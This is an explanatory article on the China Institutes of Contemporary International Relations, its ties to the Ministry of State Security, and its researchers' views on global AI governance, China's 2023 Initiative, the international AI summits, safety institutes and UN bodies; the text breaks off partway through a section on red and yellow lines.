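# The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) on global AI governance and China's proposals

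## What CICIR is, and the proposals and summits it comments on

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a state research body in Beijing that works on foreign policy and security. It belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, but its researchers also work in public, writing for journals, hosting foreign scholars and teaching graduate students. Some of them, including Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, write about the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). This covers the declarations, company promises, testing bodies and UN resolutions with which governments try to manage a technology that crosses borders. The Chinese government published its own position in October 2023 as the Global AI Governance Initiative. A CICIR researcher's article is a different kind of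 evidence about what China wants than a government document, even where the wording is nearly the same.

### A research institute inside an intelligence ministry

Sources disagree about whether CICIR was founded in 1965 or 1980. The Statesman's Yearbook's *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations* (2018) gives 1965. CICIR's own website gives 1980 and credits a directive of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), a study by the Open Source Center, a US government unit that analysed foreign media. The public institute probably dates from 1980 and the unit behind it from 1965. Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, trace CICIR to a bureau of the Central Investigation Department, the Communist Party's old foreign intelligence service. The bureau was already doing research from open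 sources around 1965. In 1983 the party merged the department, including the bureau, into the new Ministry of State Security.

The evidence linking CICIR to the Ministry of State Security is good, though Chinese media rarely mention the link. Joske and Jeon found that CICIR was the ministry's 8th Bureau in the 1980s and its 11th from the 1990s. The ministry renumbered its bureaus in or soon after 2018, and CICIR's current number is not public. Inside the ministry it is called the Research Bureau. Joske and Jeon cite a 2013 photograph of Fu Mengzi, a CICIR vice president, speaking in front of a screen that gives him a second title, deputy chief of an unnamed ministry's research bureau. The Open Source Center cites a 2009 article in a magazine of the state news agency Xinhua that called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. It also cites the career of Geng Huichang, who was CICIR's president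 from 1990 to 1993 and became Minister of State Security in 2007, but it found no other senior ministry official with a known CICIR past.

The ministry does counter-espionage, foreign intelligence, cyber operations and some domestic surveillance (Greitens 2025, *Counter-Espionage and State Security*). CICIR's role is analysis, and it also houses the country's main research institute on Xi Jinping's "comprehensive state security concept", a 2014 doctrine that treats foreign and domestic threats as connected.

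In 2011 CICIR had 380 staff and eleven research institutes, most of them devoted to a region and none with technology or cyber security in its name. By 2024 it had an Institute of Science, Technology and Cyber Security, which is the affiliation given in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Li, 2024). The author note in *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a new serial from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists Li Yan as director and research professor at that CICIR institute.

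For a reader of a signed article, the ministry link mostly shows who employs the author and who that employer's customers are. CICIR says its functions include sending research to "relevant government departments" and carrying out government commissions. The Open Source Center cites the political scientist David Shambaugh, who named the party's top foreign-policy group as CICIR's principal customer and said the ministry paid most of its bills. The head of an institute there is unlikely to publish an attack on a policy that Xi launched, so agreement with the government is weak evidence of what the author privately thinks. A proposal that doesn't appear in the official texts is more interesting, because somebody chose to add it.

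CICIR's link to the ministry does not show that the ministry ordered, edited or approved any particular article, nor does it make the article Chinese policy. CICIR also writes for the government and the public through separate channels, so a published paper is weak evidence of what the same researcher writes in an internal report.

The place of publication can also mislead readers about whether an author works at CICIR, so the name and post under the title are a better guide. CICIR's journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, publishes outside authors too. Interpret: China, a translation project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, carries six articles from the journal on US military action in Venezuela, and only two of the six authors work at CICIR. The others come from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Central Party School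 and the army's National Defense University. Conversely, Li Yan works at CICIR, but the long paper of June 2026 appeared in another institution's publication.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China launched the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering on its overseas infrastructure programme (Xinhua, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, 2023). The first AI summit was held in Britain two weeks later. The English version that China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission is dated 20 October. The text is short, with a preamble and eleven points, nearly all of them sentences about what countries "should" do. It sets no deadlines or penalties and names no country.

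The preamble asks all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". In practice, this means AI governance cannot be only about risk. Countries have to account for the development they prevent by slowing AI down for safety, as well as for the risks of pursuing only growth. The preamble does not say how to trade one against the other, and CICIR's researchers have written a lot about that question.

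The sovereignty rule requires anyone providing AI products or services in another country to respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. The Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, adds that providers should accept the jurisdiction of those laws. The rule would apply equally to Chinese companies abroad and American companies in China. The same point opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs and "social systems". The Chinese text objects to using an *advantage* in AI technology for these ends, which points to the leading AI powers.

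China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The most likely target is the US limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Henshall (2023) reports in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that the US Commerce Department tightened these limits on 17 October, one day before the launch. The text was very likely drafted before then, but the original controls were already a year old. China's proposed remedy, in the same point, is for countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technology as open source.

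A single point on testing comes closest to what Western specialists call AI safety. China supports a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, with "tiered and category-based management", so that riskier systems get stricter treatment. Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a requirement that covers every AI system without exception. The text does not define the risk levels or specify who would run the tests or what would happen if a system failed. Another point calls for consensus-based decisions, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". A government that disliked a particular test could cite all three against it.

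A single sentence covers military AI, stating that all countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible. Other sentences are about privacy, bias, ethics reviews and the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups.

The eleventh and last point calls for developing countries to have more representation and voice, and for all countries to have equal rights, opportunities and rules in AI development and governance. It says richer countries should help close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. China also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". With this careful wording, the government commits itself only to talks about such an institution and does not specify its powers, membership or budget.

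### *Anquan*: safety or security

Much of this vocabulary depends on one Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety", the absence of accidental harm from a system, and "security", the protection of a system or country from attack or threat. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, notes that *anquan* is the ordinary translation of "safety" in "AI safety summit" and also the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". It also appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security.

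In the official English version, the UN institution would help coordinate "major issues concerning international AI development, security, and governance". "Security" suggests cyberattacks, weapons and rivalry between states, but the Chinese word can also mean "safety", which would suggest a body that checks whether advanced models behave as their makers intended.

China's own translators have rendered the same Chinese terms inconsistently. In the 2023 Initiative, AI should become more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". In the Shanghai Declaration, which a Chinese-hosted AI conference issued in July 2024, the same four terms are translated as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". A Chinese plan of September 2024 ends with a promise to address risks of "ethics, safety and security", where "safety and security" translates the single word *anquan*. The Initiative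 also uses "social security" to mean the security of society, not pensions.

So a change from "security" to "safety" in an English translation is not evidence of a change in Chinese policy. Readers have to judge from context which sense of *anquan* is meant. "Security" is the better guess in passages that mention hostile states or cyber defence, and "safety" in passages that mention model testing or loss of control. Li's 2024 paper, on how AI affects *guojia anquan* (national security), clearly uses the word in the sense of "security".

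### The summits and the safety institutes

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of former prime minister Liz Truss, and defended the choice by arguing that a serious AI strategy has to try to engage all the leading AI powers. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led a delegation of academics and spoke at the opening session. According to Xinhua, the delegation promoted the Initiative and asked for more representation of developing countries. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and the right of all nations to develop AI. Bill Drexel, a Washington think tank analyst interviewed by Henshall, took this as an allusion to the American chip controls. The 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, including China and the United States, recognised the risks of advanced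 AI and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on its safety.

Chinese representatives attended the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI, a Beijing-based developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies voluntarily promised to set risk thresholds for their most capable models. But China was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul to build a network of AI safety institutes.

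An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The institutes also do technical research, help to develop standards and run joint exercises. When their international network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, it had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions, but DigiChina could not establish why China itself was missing. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have been slow to set up an institute, or may have feared the embarrassment of founding one and then not being invited.

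China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association", which is more accurate because it joins eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CICIR is not a member. In Paris, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, described the network as equivalent to other countries' institutes and said that China had preferred a network so that everyone could take part, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by CISS, a Tsinghua research centre. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented the Chinese government at the summit. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain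 refused to sign.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time both China and the United States endorsed the closing declaration.

By then the two original institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The international network did the same in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British change can disappear in Chinese, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

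### The steps at the United Nations

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity building, which means help with training, infrastructure and institutions so that a country can develop, use and regulate AI itself. It passed by consensus with the support of more than 140 countries, as Fu Ying recalled in Paris. Such resolutions do not bind states. The first concrete offers came in a separate plan of 27 September 2024, in which China promised ten AI workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025, along with joint laboratories and help with data and infrastructure.

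A few days before that plan, on 22 September, world leaders in New York had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, they committed to create two AI bodies. The Chinese government called in July 2025 for both to start work early, and the General Assembly set them up by resolution that August. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others meet regularly to discuss policy.

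Neither can make rules or inspect anyone, so both fall well short of the "international institution to govern AI" that China had offered to discuss in 2023. The Dialogue does meet China's other condition by giving every UN member a seat, which the ten-member network of safety institutes never offered. China has also proposed a new intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

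## CICIR's case for development, the United Nations and the Global South

CICIR's public case for giving developing countries and the UN a larger part in AI governance comes largely from one author, Li Yan, who made it in a short commentary in May 2024 and in more detail in a June 2026 paper. Li argues that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries if the countries and companies that lead the technology also write its rules. Li therefore thinks the UN should lead on governance, because every country has a seat there.

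### The 2024 commentary

Li's commentary appeared on 11 May 2024 on the China Social Sciences Network, a website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It is one of five pieces on the Initiative in *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024). An editor compiled the text, probably from an interview, and it is imprecise in places.

Its main claim is that governing AI matters because security and development have to be balanced. Li uses *anquan* here mostly to mean safety, including whether the technology itself is safe and what ethical problems it brings. Li wants governments to divide the risks into those of the technology, its applications, its rules and its overall effect on society. Li treats risks that nobody can predict as high.

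On development, Li credits the Initiative with raising the problem of a "new North-South gap". The Initiative does not use this phrase, which is stronger than its own wording. The phrase puts AI in the same category as older disputes between rich and poor countries over trade and industry, in which poor countries complained about the rules as well as their own lack of means.

Li then says that AI should not be winner-takes-all, with the strong staying strong, and that only shared development can benefit humanity. Developing countries, in Li's view, should set out to understand AI themselves rather than wait for it to arrive. Li presents China as knowing their situation from long experience. But in the same commentary Li also calls China a major AI power with a major power's responsibilities, and doesn't discuss how the interests of a country that sells AI might differ from those of a country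 that only buys it.

Lang Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, read the Initiative differently in the same collection, describing its main purpose as preventing risk. The emphasis on balance and the North-South gap is therefore partly Li's own choice, even though the collection exists to praise a government document.

### Four gaps and their causes

The 2026 paper, *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, opens the research articles in Fudan's *Global AI Innovative Governance*. In it Li describes governance in terms of supply and demand. Countries want help to develop AI and protection from its risks, and both demands are growing faster than the supply of rules and institutions. Li divides the shortfall into four gaps:

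- The mechanism gap is a lack of binding rules. Most of what exists is principles, declarations and company promises, with little enforcement or accountability.
- The capacity gap is a lack of means to detect, trace and respond to harm. Li's examples include deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and "malicious fine-tuning", which means retraining a model for harmful purposes.
- The efficiency gap is one of speed. AI changes in months, weeks or even days, while governments take years to negotiate.
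- The equity gap is one of influence. Developed countries and large technology companies dominate, and the rules favour them.

Li argues that more goodwill and better institutions alone would not close these gaps, because the gaps have three deeper causes. One is the technology itself. AI can learn and generate things on its own, it has spread into almost every field before anyone understands its limits, and there is no historical model for governing it.

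A second cause is what Li calls the laws of technology governance. Li uses a standard idea in technology policy, the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, and that by the time they are clear, society depends on the technology and changing it is difficult. Li adds that mistakes in regulation may be irreversible, which makes governments hesitate. This is hard to reconcile with Li's advice that countries can only learn to govern AI by trial and error.

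The third cause is geopolitics. Major powers compete over chips, talent, data and standards, and distrust makes it hard for them to share information or assess risks together.

The causes don't explain all four gaps equally well. Because AI is new and develops quickly, governments would be slow to respond and short of tools even if countries were on good terms. But novelty and speed don't explain why developing countries in particular have so little influence. To explain this equity gap, Li needs geopolitics and the market power of large companies, so a political decision could do more to narrow it than the other three.

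### Four paradoxes

Li says these causes produce four "paradoxes", though they are closer to trade-offs a government makes between two benefits.

The first is between security control and innovation. Li's examples are the EU's AI Act, which critics say burdens smaller companies, and the looser approach that the United States took for a time, which critics say let hidden dangers build up. The pairing is fair, but Li reports the criticisms without checking whether either is accurate.

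Li calls the second paradox, between international coordination and national interests, the most intractable. AI's risks cross borders, but developed countries want markets and control of standards, while developing countries want technology, fair treatment and the right to develop. Companies and civil society have other aims. As evidence, Li cites the AI summits, which have mostly ended in voluntary guidelines and declarations.

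Li illustrates the third, between national security and the global public interest, with a case from 2026. The US Department of War put the AI company Anthropic on a restricted list after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. This dispute was between a government and a company in the same country, so it provides little evidence of how two states would settle a similar conflict. Li offers no comparable Chinese case.

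The fourth is between ethical consensus and cultural diversity. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, won broad support for its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, but countries interpret the principles differently. Li says that Western values stress individual rights, privacy and algorithmic transparency, while Eastern cultures stress social well-being, overall security and stability. Li gives no evidence for this contrast, which leaves out disagreement within each group. But even if the contrast is wrong, governments can agree to the same statement about "fairness" and then act differently.

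### Why the UN should lead

Li doesn't set out the case for the UN as a formal argument. Put together from different parts of the paper, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI's supply chains, data flows and risks cross borders, so no country can govern it alone.
2. A few developed countries and large companies dominate the present rules, which favour their interests.
3. Countries whose interests the rules ignore will have little reason to cooperate.
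4. The UN is the most universal and representative forum there is.
5. So the UN should lead, and developing countries should have a voice in setting the agenda, making the rules and overseeing them.

Li never quite states the third premise, but the argument needs something like it. The premise's strength depends on the problem. It is strong for deepfake fraud and cyberattacks because an attacker can work from almost anywhere, so a country that lacks the means or the will to cooperate is a weak point for everyone else.

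The argument that AI rules need broad participation to work is much weaker for the most capable models. Few countries host the companies that build them, and an agreement among those few could cover most of the activity even if no others joined. The other countries would still suffer from a serious accident, so in fairness they have a good claim to be heard, but this doesn't show that a rule made without them would fail.

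The efficiency gap is another problem for UN leadership. Li complains that global governance moves gradually and by consensus, and a forum of every country is unlikely to move faster. The paper proposes a division of labour in which the UN supplies authority and a common agenda, and quicker arrangements develop around it.

Some of these would be technical. Li proposes regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test new systems under supervision, and a global monitoring network that would use AI to spot deepfakes, automated cyberattacks and models escaping their controls. Li doesn't say who would run the network, or whether governments would have to open their own companies' systems to it. Many would refuse, and they could cite the Initiative's emphasis on sovereignty to justify it.

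In 2024, CICIR and fourteen other Chinese institutions issued the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which China Daily (2024) carried on 22 November. The institutions call the UN the main channel for AI governance and want work towards an international AI governance body under it. This goes further than the government's Initiative, which had only supported discussions about such a body. They also want international agreements on AI rules "based on universal participation", and a UN framework for assessing AI risks that takes account of developing countries' interests.

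Li's 2026 paper supports the UN's leading role and better coordination among existing forums such as UNESCO and the G20. It doesn't repeat the joint report's call for a new governing body. The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue may have made that call less pressing, or Li may have come to think it unrealistic, since the paper tells readers to lower their expectations. The joint report is weak evidence of what Li or CICIR wanted in 2024, because any of the fifteen institutions could have written the passage containing the call.

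### What "AI for development" would involve

Li says developing countries need technology transfer, technical assistance, training and institutions, and investment in computing and data infrastructure. The joint report is a little more specific about computing. Its fifteen sponsors want countries, "especially developing ones", to receive computing power and algorithms so they can build their own applications.

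The items depend on one another. A health ministry with trained staff but no computing power has to rent it, probably from a foreign company. If the ministry has computing power but no local data, its system may work badly for its own patients. Li also counts standards, industrial dominance and shares of the profits as parts of the AI divide, so a country could have plenty of AI and still be disadvantaged.

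Li also cites the American writers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee for the idea that automation may in the long run hurt developing countries, whose main advantage is cheap labour, more than rich ones. If that is right, AI can harm a country that doesn't use it. This makes the case for help stronger than an appeal to share the benefits, though training and data centres would not by themselves replace the lost factory work.

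Neither text has a budget, a timetable or a list of funders. The Chinese government has made some quantified promises, including Xi's offer to developing countries of 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*. Spread over more than a hundred countries, that averages fewer than ten places a year for each. This could help a small regulator, but it is much less than the transfer of technology and computing that Li describes.

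Releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and adapt them, is probably the cheapest way to transfer technology. The Initiative favours open source for this reason. Li's 2026 paper doesn't mention open source, although it lists malicious fine-tuning among the risks, and open release makes that easier. A government that wants both wide access and tight control has to decide which models are safe to release, and Li gives no test for that.

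### Other authors at CICIR

It is hard to tell how widely Li's colleagues share these views. Yang Mingjie (2024), also of CICIR, discussed AI governance in the journal *World Economics and Politics*, but the essay is mainly about what Xi's security concept contributes to theory. It was one of six commissioned for the concept's tenth anniversary.

*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) warns that AI is concentrating power in a few technology giants and may sharpen geopolitical competition, a concern that fits the equity gap well. This Li Yan is director of CICIR's President's Office and is probably not the other CICIR author whose name is spelled the same way in English. The other Li holds a different post, and the director's other articles for China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, are about European strategy and American politics.

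CICIR's own journal published a long article, *The Dilemma and Solution of Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Zhao Shenhong, 2024), but Zhao works at the Central Party School. Zhao also recommends multilateralism, and openly blames the United States and other Western countries for turning governance into a confrontation between camps. Li, the CICIR researcher, is milder on this point, writing mostly of competition between "major powers" and complaining once about "certain countries" that want to preserve their dominance.

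### Starting with what countries already agree on

Li advises governments to begin with the "largest common denominator", meaning issues that are urgent, technically manageable and already close to consensus, rather than try to settle everything at once. The 2026 paper lists six groups of such issues: risk grading and shared early warnings, safety assessment of large models, data security and privacy, deepfake detection, defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and human oversight of autonomous weapons.

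This is a sensible way to build trust, but some of the choices are odd. Under the fourth paradox, Li names autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the limits of data use as subjects on which countries' ethical views differ markedly, yet all three also appear among the supposedly easy issues. Li could answer that engineers can cooperate on tracing deepfakes while their governments still disagree about which ones to ban. That answer works less well for weapons, because the main difficulty there is agreeing on the rule.

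The list also has nothing on technology transfer, computing power or training. Li emphasizes the AI divide in the diagnosis and returns to it in the conclusion, but every early priority is about managing risk. The likely reason is that rich countries haven't agreed to hand over technology, and a strategy that starts from what everyone accepts will tend to postpone what weaker countries most want.

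From there, "small cooperation" is supposed to lead to "large mechanisms". Two or more countries would work together on technical tasks that aren't too sensitive, such as testing models or aligning standards, and others could copy what worked. Countries would take on easy tasks before difficult ones, and technical work before rules. Companies, universities and industry associations could start without waiting for their governments.

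### The core circle and exclusive groups

As the next step, Li proposes a "core governance circle" of countries that largely agree, already cooperate well and have complementary interests. They would share information, align standards, test models together and respond jointly to emergencies. Their results would gradually attract other countries.

A circle that tests models, shares its methods and admits newcomers would not obviously conflict with the Chinese government's opposition to "exclusive groups". The Chinese text of the Initiative objects to forming such groups and maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development. Li never discusses the apparent conflict, though the intention that the circle should grow partly answers it.

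The reply is incomplete without rules for admitting members. Li doesn't say who would choose the first members, whether a country could join on request, or whether later members could reopen standards set by the founders. If they couldn't, the equity gap would recur, because most developing countries would be accepting rules that others had written.

Defenders of the ten-member network of AI safety institutes could also use Li's argument for a core circle. The network did much of what Li wants from such a circle, among governments that found it easy to work together. Anyone who accepts the argument for a circle that includes China has to judge the network by the same standard, asking whether it obstructs other governments and whether they can join.

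The most serious problem is who would be in the circle, and Li names no members. The United States and China matter most for testing the most capable models, and they don't have the "high degree of consensus" that Li requires. A circle of countries that agree with China would be easier to form, but it would leave out most of the leading developers.

The World AI Cooperation Organization may show how this develops. Xinhua reported that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, a month after the date on Li's paper. The paper doesn't mention the organisation, so it would be wrong to equate the organisation with Li's core circle. But like the core circle, it starts with a minority of the world's states, and its terms for later members will matter in the same way.

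### Whether capacity building restrains the leading developers

Training officials in a country that imports its AI does not by itself change what a developer in California or Beijing does. Li doesn't claim that it would, and doesn't directly reply to the objection.

CICIR could reply that a country with skilled testers can inspect a foreign model, attach conditions to its sale or refuse it. If enough countries did this, companies would have a commercial reason to meet their standards. The Initiative's rule that foreign providers must obey local law would give these countries a basis for such controls. Li's 2024 paper on AI and national security supports a similar argument, since it uses "capacity building" to mean a state's practical ability to protect itself, a tougher idea than development aid.

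Even so, the pressure would be limited, because a company can stay out of a small market. Testing at the point of sale also comes too late for dangers that arise while a developer is training a model or using it internally.

Capacity building does more for the countries that receive it. Lang Ping argued in 2024 that a country with strong security capabilities may not feel threatened by something that would alarm a weaker one. The head of a Singapore digital economy institute told Xinhua in July 2026 that global AI safety has a firmer foundation when more countries can develop and govern AI. Both are good reasons to pay for training and equipment. But they concern coping with harm, and some of the countries that receive help may eventually develop powerful models themselves, which would leave more companies to monitor.

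To restrain the developers, Li relies on a separate proposal for mandatory "red lines" that would require work on a dangerous model to stop. Developing countries have no special role in that proposal.

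## How CICIR treats Western summits, safety institutes and safety language

Li Yan wants mandatory red lines because most of what governments and companies have agreed so far, including at the AI summits, is voluntary. This is Li's main criticism of the summits. Li accepts much of the safety case behind them, including the risk of human extinction, and starts from one of their results, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Li doesn't mention the AI safety institutes.

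### The summits

In the 2024 commentary, part of *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*, Li mentions only the British summit. Li cites China's attendance as an example of its willingness to respond to international agendas, and calls its general attitude abroad open and active. Li does not assess the Bletchley Declaration or say whether the summit was a good idea.

In the 2026 paper in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, Li groups the summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India with China's own World AI Conference, as new platforms that have developed alongside the UN and regional organisations. Li doesn't call the summits Western or question the hosts' motives.

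Later in the paper, Li complains that the summits' results are voluntary. Li attributes this to governments' positions being too far apart, and argues that without binding force the summits can't deal effectively with risks that cross borders. Li blames no country for this, although the American and British refusal to sign the Paris statement would have been an easy example. Li's general criticism of governance by "initiatives, principles, declarations" also applies to China's own 2023 Initiative and Shanghai Declaration, since neither is binding, but Li never says so.

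Li also sees progress in governments taking over from looser processes in which companies and civil society had a larger part. The Seoul summit does not fit this shift well, because its best-known product is a set of company promises. Yet Li calls such promises indispensable to the system and cites more than fifty such pledges and codes worldwide. Li seems to want companies to keep making promises while governments turn some of them into obligations.

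### The missing safety institutes

Li's survey of who governs AI covers UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the G7, the G20, BRICS, the EU and several others. It omits the safety institutes and their international network, but it also omits China's own counterpart, so the omission does not look like a snub to Western bodies. When discussing standards for testing models, Li credits companies and technical experts.

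Searches in Chinese and English found no signed CICIR text about the safety institutes or the Seoul summit. The results didn't include CICIR's own website, so such a text may exist.

Li's silence on the institutes is odd because Li wants much of what they do, including joint testing and shared methods for assessing large models. Li may have thought the institutes too small and technical for a broad survey, or may have preferred not to comment on a network China doesn't belong to, but the reason isn't clear from the paper.

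Chinese experts outside CICIR discuss safety institutes openly. In Paris in February 2025, Fu Ying said that China had been following the institutes' progress in different countries and that Chinese scientists kept in close touch with foreign colleagues, according to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

Gao Longxu (2024) had already previewed the network's first meeting in a briefing for CISS, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("Preview of the meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes"). Gao expected some benefits, since members could agree on how to test risky models, share data and experts, and spare companies from having to meet different rules in each country.

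Gao also expected the meeting to push AI governance further into camps. Countries around the G7 would agree on standards and share information with each other, and their standards would become a technical barrier to everyone else. Gao described a "core circle" whose members cooperate closely and an outer circle whose members face stricter checks for access to technology. This closely resembles the core governance circle that Li recommended in 2026, but Gao presents it as a danger. Gao and Li probably disagree more about who would be in the core circle than about the arrangement itself.

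Gao also worried that governments might compete to host summits and announce new policies, using up money and attention without changing much. These were all predictions, made before Gao could know what the network would do. But they show that a Chinese analyst could see the institutes as both useful and exclusive.

### What CICIR signed in 2024

The 2024 joint report that China Daily carried is the closest thing to a CICIR statement on the safety institutes, and it doesn't name them either. The fifteen institutions behind the report treat the British summit neutrally. They say Britain sees AI as a way to increase its global influence, and credit it with the first international declaration on AI "security". The English version also calls the meeting a "Security Summit", almost certainly because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

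An appendix to the joint report lists the Bletchley Declaration and two documents from Seoul, including the statement of intent on AI safety science, in which governments agreed to build a network of safety institutes. The institutions also note that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and mention promises on testing, information sharing, cybersecurity and vulnerability reporting by outsiders.

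In a later passage, they call "security research networks" important participants in AI governance. If "security" stands for *anquan* here too, the phrase could include the safety institutes, whose network first met in the same week that China Daily carried the text. But the phrase is general and could equally refer to academic groups.

The joint report is more critical elsewhere than in its account of the summits. The institutions say that platforms led by developed countries have existed longer and have more influence, and that some countries have obstructed cooperation by drawing ideological lines and building exclusive blocs. They don't say whether the summits or the network of safety institutes count as such blocs.

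None of this is good evidence of CICIR's own view. Any of the fifteen institutions could have written these passages, and much of the wording closely follows the government's Initiative, as one would expect of a text that so many institutions had to accept. A sponsor's researchers can evidently choose a different emphasis when they write under their own names. Lang Ping's institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was also a sponsor. The joint report calls for a balance between development and security, but Lang, writing alone in the same year, described preventing risk as the Initiative's main purpose.

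### The risks Li accepts

In the 2026 paper, Li uses "security" as the broad term and divides the risks into political, economic, social, military and technical. The technical risks include false outputs, attacks that fool a model, models that escape their controls, and emergent abilities that nobody planned. Much of what Western specialists call AI safety would fall into this group. Li says these flaws will be hard to remove completely and could have irreversible consequences.

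Later in the paper, Li goes much further, citing appeals by hundreds of scientists and executives to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority and backing their call for binding agreements. Li says governments should give up wishful thinking and short-sighted competition and accept that more capable models may bring risks nobody can control.

Li had raised loss of control before. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, summarises a 2025 interview in which Li named two global dangers. The first was that people lose control of advanced systems that learn by themselves. The second was that great powers misjudge each other because the technology is so uncertain, and slide into a confrontation they can't manage. The second danger makes the first worse, because a government that overestimates a rival's progress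 has a reason to continue development even when its own tests show problems.

This is not necessarily CICIR's settled view. In December 2024 the office head at CICIR's research centre on Xi's security concept published an essay on AI and national security, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The essay covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks, deepfakes and social disruption. It rejects developing AI first and governing it later, but it also counts falling behind other countries in AI as a security risk. Concordia AI found no explicit discussion of losing control of AI.

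The same essay calls for an international AI institution under the UN. This is better evidence that someone at CICIR wanted such a body in 2024 than the joint report is.

In the 2024 collection, Lang Ping, who is not at CICIR, sorts these risks into accidental and deliberate harm, and argues that technical precautions can deal with the first but not the second. Lang also wants to grade threats by whether they affect a country's overall, major or ordinary interests. Despite the emphasis on prevention, Lang says that a country with enough capability can embrace risk and need not fear it.

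Li and Lang never disagreed much. In 2024 Li emphasized balance and Lang emphasized prevention, but both thought development needed a secure basis. By 2026 Li was saying that extreme risks must be prevented before any harm occurs and that the limits should not be negotiable, which is closer to Lang's emphasis in 2024 than to Li's own. However, Li's 2024 commentary was short and may have left out extreme risks for lack of space.

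### What Li objects to

Li regards national security as a legitimate first priority for every government, but objects in the 2026 paper to governments that stretch the idea too far and use it for political ends. Li says this leads to split supply chains, barriers to data, rival standards and opposing camps. Li also thinks dropping security limits altogether would be dangerous, because it would allow mass surveillance and unrestricted military use of AI.

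Li gives no test for when a security claim has gone too far. American limits on chip sales are the obvious target, though Li doesn't name them. But Li also lists self-reliant supply chains among the real security interests of states, and American and Chinese officials could both cite that passage to defend their own countries' restrictions.

Li's other objections are to rules written by a few countries and companies, and to bloc politics. Li mostly writes about unnamed major powers in the 2026 paper, but was much blunter about blocs in the 2025 interview. According to Concordia AI, Li accused the United States of loosening rules at home while conducting technology diplomacy with a small group of allies and shutting others out. Li also said that Washington sees China's rise as a "tech war", much as it once tried to contain the Soviet Union and Japan.

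The interview and the paper probably differ partly because the interview was about competition between the two countries and the paper is about what governments could do together. Still, someone who read only the paper would underestimate how much Li blames Washington. Li may have been thinking of the safety institutes when speaking of a small group of allies, but Concordia AI's summary does not connect the two.

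### Red lines and yellow lines

In the 2026 paper, Li responds to voluntary promises by proposing a two-level scheme. A model's level would depend on how severe the risk is, how widely it could spread, how well people can control it and what consequences it could have.

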